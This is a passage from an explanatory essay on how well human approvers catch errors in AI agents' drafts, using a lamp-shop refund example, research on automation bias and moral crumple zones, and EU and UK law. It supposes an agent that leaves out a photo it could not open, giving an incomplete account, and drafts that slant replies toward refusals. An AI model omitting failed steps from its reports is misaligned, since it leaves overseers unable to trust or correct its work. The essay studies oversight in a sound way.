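Suppose a bad draft costs the lamp shop $120, a spoiled good one costs $10, and the manager's time costs $30 an hour. At 21 seconds per draft, reading 1,000 drafts takes her nearly six hours and costs $175. With the first agent and a false-alarm rate of 5%, she spoils about 48 of the 950 good drafts, so the net benefit is:

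(15 × $120) − (47.5 × $10) − $175 = $1,150

With the better agent, she would probably raise fewer false alarms too, since people do so when errors are rare. If her false-alarm rate falls to 2%, the net benefit becomes:

(1.5 × $120) − (19.8 × $10) − $175 = −$193

Approval now costs the shop more than it saves. It would break even if each bad draft cost about $250. The same approver could therefore be a waste of money for lamp refunds but well worth paying for in a clinic, where a missed emergency can be fatal. It makes sense to base approval on how much harm an error could do, and to let minor messages go out without it.

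### A slant that no single draft reveals

The formula counts only drafts that are individually bad, so it doesn't measure a small bias spread across many acceptable ones.

The experiment by Röttger and colleagues shows why an approver would struggle to see such a bias. With the AI's help, writers seemed 7.8 points more confident on a 100-point scale. But readers' confidence ratings varied widely, with a standard deviation of 24.1 points for people's own paragraphs and 20.5 for the AI versions. Nobody could tell from one confident paragraph whether the confidence came from the AI or the writer. With 100 unrelated paragraphs of each kind, the typical chance variation in the difference between the two averages would be much smaller:

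√(24.1² ÷ 100 + 20.5² ÷ 100) ≈ 3.2 points

A shift of 7.8 points would then stand out, but an approver never sees 100 paragraphs of each kind side by side.

Suppose 300 of the lamp shop's customers ask for a late refund each year. The manager would refuse 40% of them (120) if she wrote her own replies, but she refuses 55% (165) when she works from the agent's drafts. Because of the drafts, 45 more customers miss out on a full or partial refund. Every refusal follows the shop's terms, so those customers would still get nothing even if she caught every false statement in the drafts.

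The effect could spread further when many agents share the same parts. Hsu and colleagues describe financial firms whose staff build agents on a common platform. One of them, the bank BNY, reports that 20,000 employees do so. A fault in a shared component would appear in every agent at once, but assessments of individual agents would not reveal it. Hsu and colleagues are concerned with security faults, such as a template that gives agents too much access. A shared instruction to be strict about deadlines would spread the same way and be harder to recognise as a fault.

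### Cases the approver knows only through the agent

An approver often relies on the agent for the facts as well as the wording. Suppose the lamp-shop agent can't open the customer's photo and writes its refusal without mentioning the photo. If the manager's screen shows only the agent's summary and the draft, she has no reason to suspect a photo exists.

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes a similar problem that operators faced at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. The reactor was losing cooling water through a valve that had jammed open. The control room had no direct indicator of the reactor's water level, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. Thinking there was too much water, they shut off the pumps supplying more, and over a third of the core melted. They knew something was wrong, but in Elish's account they didn't have enough information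 or authority to correct it.

Missing information limits how many bad drafts an approver can catch. If ten of the 50 bad drafts look correct to anyone who sees only the agent's account, even a perfect approver can stop only 40. An approver who catches 30% of those 40 stops 12, so 38 go out. More training or more time per draft would not lower that number below ten.

Software can make it possible for the manager to catch more errors by displaying the customer's message, photo and order directly from the shop's records. It can also record failed steps automatically, so the manager learns about an unopened file even if the agent doesn't mention it.

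### Approvals as training data

A company may record which drafts people approve and train its model to write more like the approved drafts. This works well if approval means the draft was right. But in the first example, the approver sent 35 of the 50 bad drafts, so the company would train its model on 70% of the bad drafts as if they were good.

Training on such data can still reduce errors, but it works best on errors that approvers notice. In the example of 50 bad drafts, again half with visible errors and half with hidden ones, suppose training reduces each kind in proportion to how often the approver rejected it. Drafts with visible errors fall by 55%, from 25 to about 11, and those with hidden errors fall by 5%, from 25 to about 24. The next 1,000 drafts then contain about 35 bad ones, of which the approver stops about seven and sends 28.

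Customers are better off, because they receive 28 bad drafts instead of 35. But the approver's catch rate has fallen from 30% to 21%, even though she reads exactly as before. Anyone judging by the company's records would also overestimate the improvement, because her rejections of bad drafts have halved, from 15 to about seven, while the number reaching customers has fallen by only a fifth.

Training doesn't correct a slant that approvers accept, and may strengthen it. Each time the manager sends a refusal where she would have offered $60, the company records another successful refusal and has no record of the offer she would have made. This loop is a prediction. The closest experimental evidence is Röttger's finding that writers liked the AI's paragraphs less after a filter made them more faithful.

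A company can avoid much of the problem by treating approval without edits as weak evidence that a draft was good. It could give more weight to replies that people wrote before seeing a draft, and to a sample of drafts that experts have fact-checked.

### What approval does well

An approver who reads the draft at all will stop some obvious errors, such as a reply to the wrong customer or a refund of $12,000 for a $120 lamp. The experiments with planted errors provide little evidence about these, because researchers mostly chose mistakes that a busy person could miss. Approvers may therefore catch a high share of obvious errors even if they catch few subtle ones, though those who don't look at the draft will miss both.

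Approval also creates a delay, which is useful whether or not the approver notices anything. Suppose a customer complains at noon that the shop has cited a 14-day limit that doesn't exist. The shop can hold any refusals still in the queue until someone has corrected the agent, which would already have sent them if there were no approval step.

The delay that an approval step adds is most useful just before an irreversible action. Hsu and colleagues sort agents' actions into 12 classes, partly by how easily people can reverse them. Writing a draft is fully reversible, sending a message to a customer is hard to reverse, and moving funds is irreversible. Judging agents by their actions alone, they consider an autonomous read-only agent less risky than one that drafts a bank transfer for one-click approval.

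An approval step also gives someone the right to block a draft. A manager who thinks the agent's refusals are too harsh can hold them back and raise the matter with the shop's owner. If the agent sent its own replies, she might not learn about the harsh ones until customers complained.

Finally, the approver takes responsibility for the reply. A customer who thinks a refusal is unfair can ask for the person who had the power to decide otherwise, and the approver has a reason to read carefully because her name is on the reply. Whether it is fair to hold her responsible depends on how much control she really had.

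### When a weak check makes a bad system acceptable

"Keep a human in the loop" is now a standard answer to worries about AI in government. In *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, Spatola (2026) finds the idea in the White House's National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence and in new state legislation.

Ben Green, a professor at the University of Michigan, argues that such rules can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), he examines 41 policies and finds that they assume people can oversee algorithms effectively, an assumption the evidence does not support. People often fail to notice when an algorithm is wrong, and when they do override it, they often make the decision worse. The policies still reassure the public, so an agency can adopt a system that would otherwise have met more resistance.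 If the system harms someone, the agency and the vendor can point to the person who was supposed to catch the mistake.

Green wants agencies to show, before they use an algorithm, that it is suitable for the decision and that the proposed oversight works. The public would then review that justification. He later gave a simpler reason why oversight fails, which is that the people doing it "are on a tight schedule" (quoted in the Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight*, 2025).

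Whether the approval step reduces the number of bad replies depends on what the shop would have done without it. If the shop would have used the agent anyway, approval stops 15 of the 50 bad drafts. But if it adopted the agent only because a manager would approve every reply, the 35 bad drafts she misses should be compared with the 30 bad replies she used to write herself. In that case, the approval rule led to five more bad replies. Green's argument is strongest in cases like this, where an organisation adopts a system because of the promise of oversight.

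A better reply is that catch rates can improve. Reviewers in Hossain's experiment, for example, caught many more harmful requests when they had fuller information. This gives organisations a reason to try improving an approval step before abandoning it, and it fits Green's demand that they test oversight before relying on it. His proposal for public review would be excessive for a lamp shop, but the shop could still test its approval step.

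British experience supports both Green and his critics. According to Inside Privacy's *UK ICO Consults on Draft Automated Decision Making Guidance*, many employers told the UK's data protection regulator that their hiring tools only supported human decisions, but the regulator's evidence suggested that humans were often not meaningfully involved. As Green would expect, the employers' description had made the tools sound safer than they were. But the regulator did not accept it, and concluded that more of the law's safeguards applied. A rule about human involvement is therefore less likely to give false reassurance if someone checks what people do.

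### Who takes the blame

Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having little control over it. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, the person's role protects the reputation of the technology and its designers.

After the accident at Three Mile Island, newspapers blamed human error in their headlines. The operators had made mistakes, but the plant's designers had given them misleading instruments, and its managers had ignored weeks of trouble with a clogged pipe.

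Elish sees the same pattern in a 2018 crash in Arizona, in which a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian. Within days, the local police chief said Uber was probably not at fault and did not rule out charges against the safety driver. Investigators later reported that the software had failed to recognise the pedestrian and that the car's built-in automatic braking was off while Uber's software was driving.

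Her account of aircraft autopilots is even closer to the case of an approval queue. Under US certification standards, an autopilot works correctly if it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over. If the handover goes badly, only the pilot is left to blame. Likewise, a company could say that its drafting agent worked as designed because it held every draft for approval. Any error that reached a customer would then count as the approver's failure, even if the company had given that person 300 drafts to approve in one morning.

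Elish points out that blame does not always fall on the operator. In the 1980s, the Therac-25 radiation therapy machine gave patients massive overdoses while indicating to technicians that it had delivered no dose. The public blamed the machine rather than the technicians, who could not have known about the fault. By the time the accidents became news, months of inquiry had already traced them to the manufacturer. Elish writes about public perceptions of blame, not legal liability, and she does not oppose automation, which she says has made flying significantly safer overall.

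Some approvers deserve the blame they get. The Wyoming lawyers who signed a motion citing eight invented cases could have looked the cases up, and had a professional duty to. Calling them a moral crumple zone would excuse them too easily. Approvers can fairly be held responsible if they had the information, time and authority to reach a different decision. The lamp-shop manager is responsible for a false 14-day limit if the shop's terms were on her screen and she had time to read them. If the queue left out the customer's photo, whoever designed the queue is mostly responsible for a refusal that ignored it.

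### What European law requires

Article 14 of the AI Act requires providers, the companies that develop high-risk AI systems, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, remain aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse the output, and stop the system. Article 26 requires deployers, the organisations that use these systems, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

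None of these duties applies yet. A law of 8 July 2026 (Regulation 2026/1744, according to FPF's *EU AI Act Timeline*, 2026) amended the Act and postponed parts of it. According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, the high-risk rules now start on 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as education and asylum, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws regulate.

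Most drafting agents will probably fall outside these rules. The Commission estimated that only 5% to 15% of AI systems on the EU market are high-risk, according to *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025). The paper also notes that a system does not count as high-risk merely because its design encourages people to over-rely on it.

Laux and Ruschemeier believe that Article 14 is the first provision of EU law to name a cognitive bias, automation bias, but they doubt that it will do much to reduce that bias. Providers must make people aware of the bias, but it arises in the deployer's workplace, where managers set the deadlines and the length of the queue. The duty is also hard to enforce. To prove that an approver was biased, a regulator would often need to know what she would have decided without the bias, and many decisions have no single right answer to compare hers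 with.

Knowing about an AI's bias may not protect reviewers from it either, since people who were warned about such bias were influenced anyway. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that the technical standards written to support the Act should refer to current research on how people work with AI. Such standards could require measuring the share of faulty drafts that reviewers catch, which a regulator could check more easily than reviewers' awareness of bias. That measure still would not reveal a slant across drafts that are each acceptable on their own.

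Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, bars decisions based solely on automated processing if they have legal or similarly significant effects on a person, with some exceptions. An organisation can't escape the rule by having someone routinely apply the software's output. On the usual interpretation, human involvement must be meaningful, which means that the person has the authority and competence to change the decision and considers all the relevant data.

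UK law has a similar test. The regulator published its guidance on applying the test, ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026), as a draft for consultation. ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026) reports that organisations apply the test inconsistently. A rejected job application could easily be significant enough for these rules to apply, but a refused refund on a $120 lamp probably isn't.

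### What to measure before relying on approval

An organisation that has never measured its approvers' catch rate should assume in its safety estimates that it is zero. Approval would still provide a delay and a chance to refuse. To claim more than that, the organisation should do the following:

- Have experts check a random sample of drafts before approvers see them, and record how serious each error is. With an error rate of 1%, they would need to read about 5,000 drafts to find 50 bad ones.
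- Measure the catch rate separately for false statements, omissions and errors of judgment, using seeded drafts, and measure the false-alarm rate at the same time.
- Check how many of the known errors an attentive expert could find using only what the approver's screen displays. This gives the highest catch rate that the approval step can reach.
- Give the same bad drafts separately to everyone who shares the checking, and count how many all of them miss.
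- Hide the drafts for a random share of cases and compare the decisions, such as how many refunds people refuse with and without a draft. This is the only item on the list that would detect a slant.
- Compare the errors that reach customers with those in replies that people write themselves, to find out whether drafting with approval is safer than the old way of working.
- Record how long people take to approve drafts and how many they handle in a shift, and check whether they catch fewer errors as the shift goes on.
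- Repeat the measurements when the agent changes. Hsu and colleagues would treat evidence about an agent as out of date after a new model or a new tool that could alter its behaviour, and an approver's catch rate can change for the same reasons.
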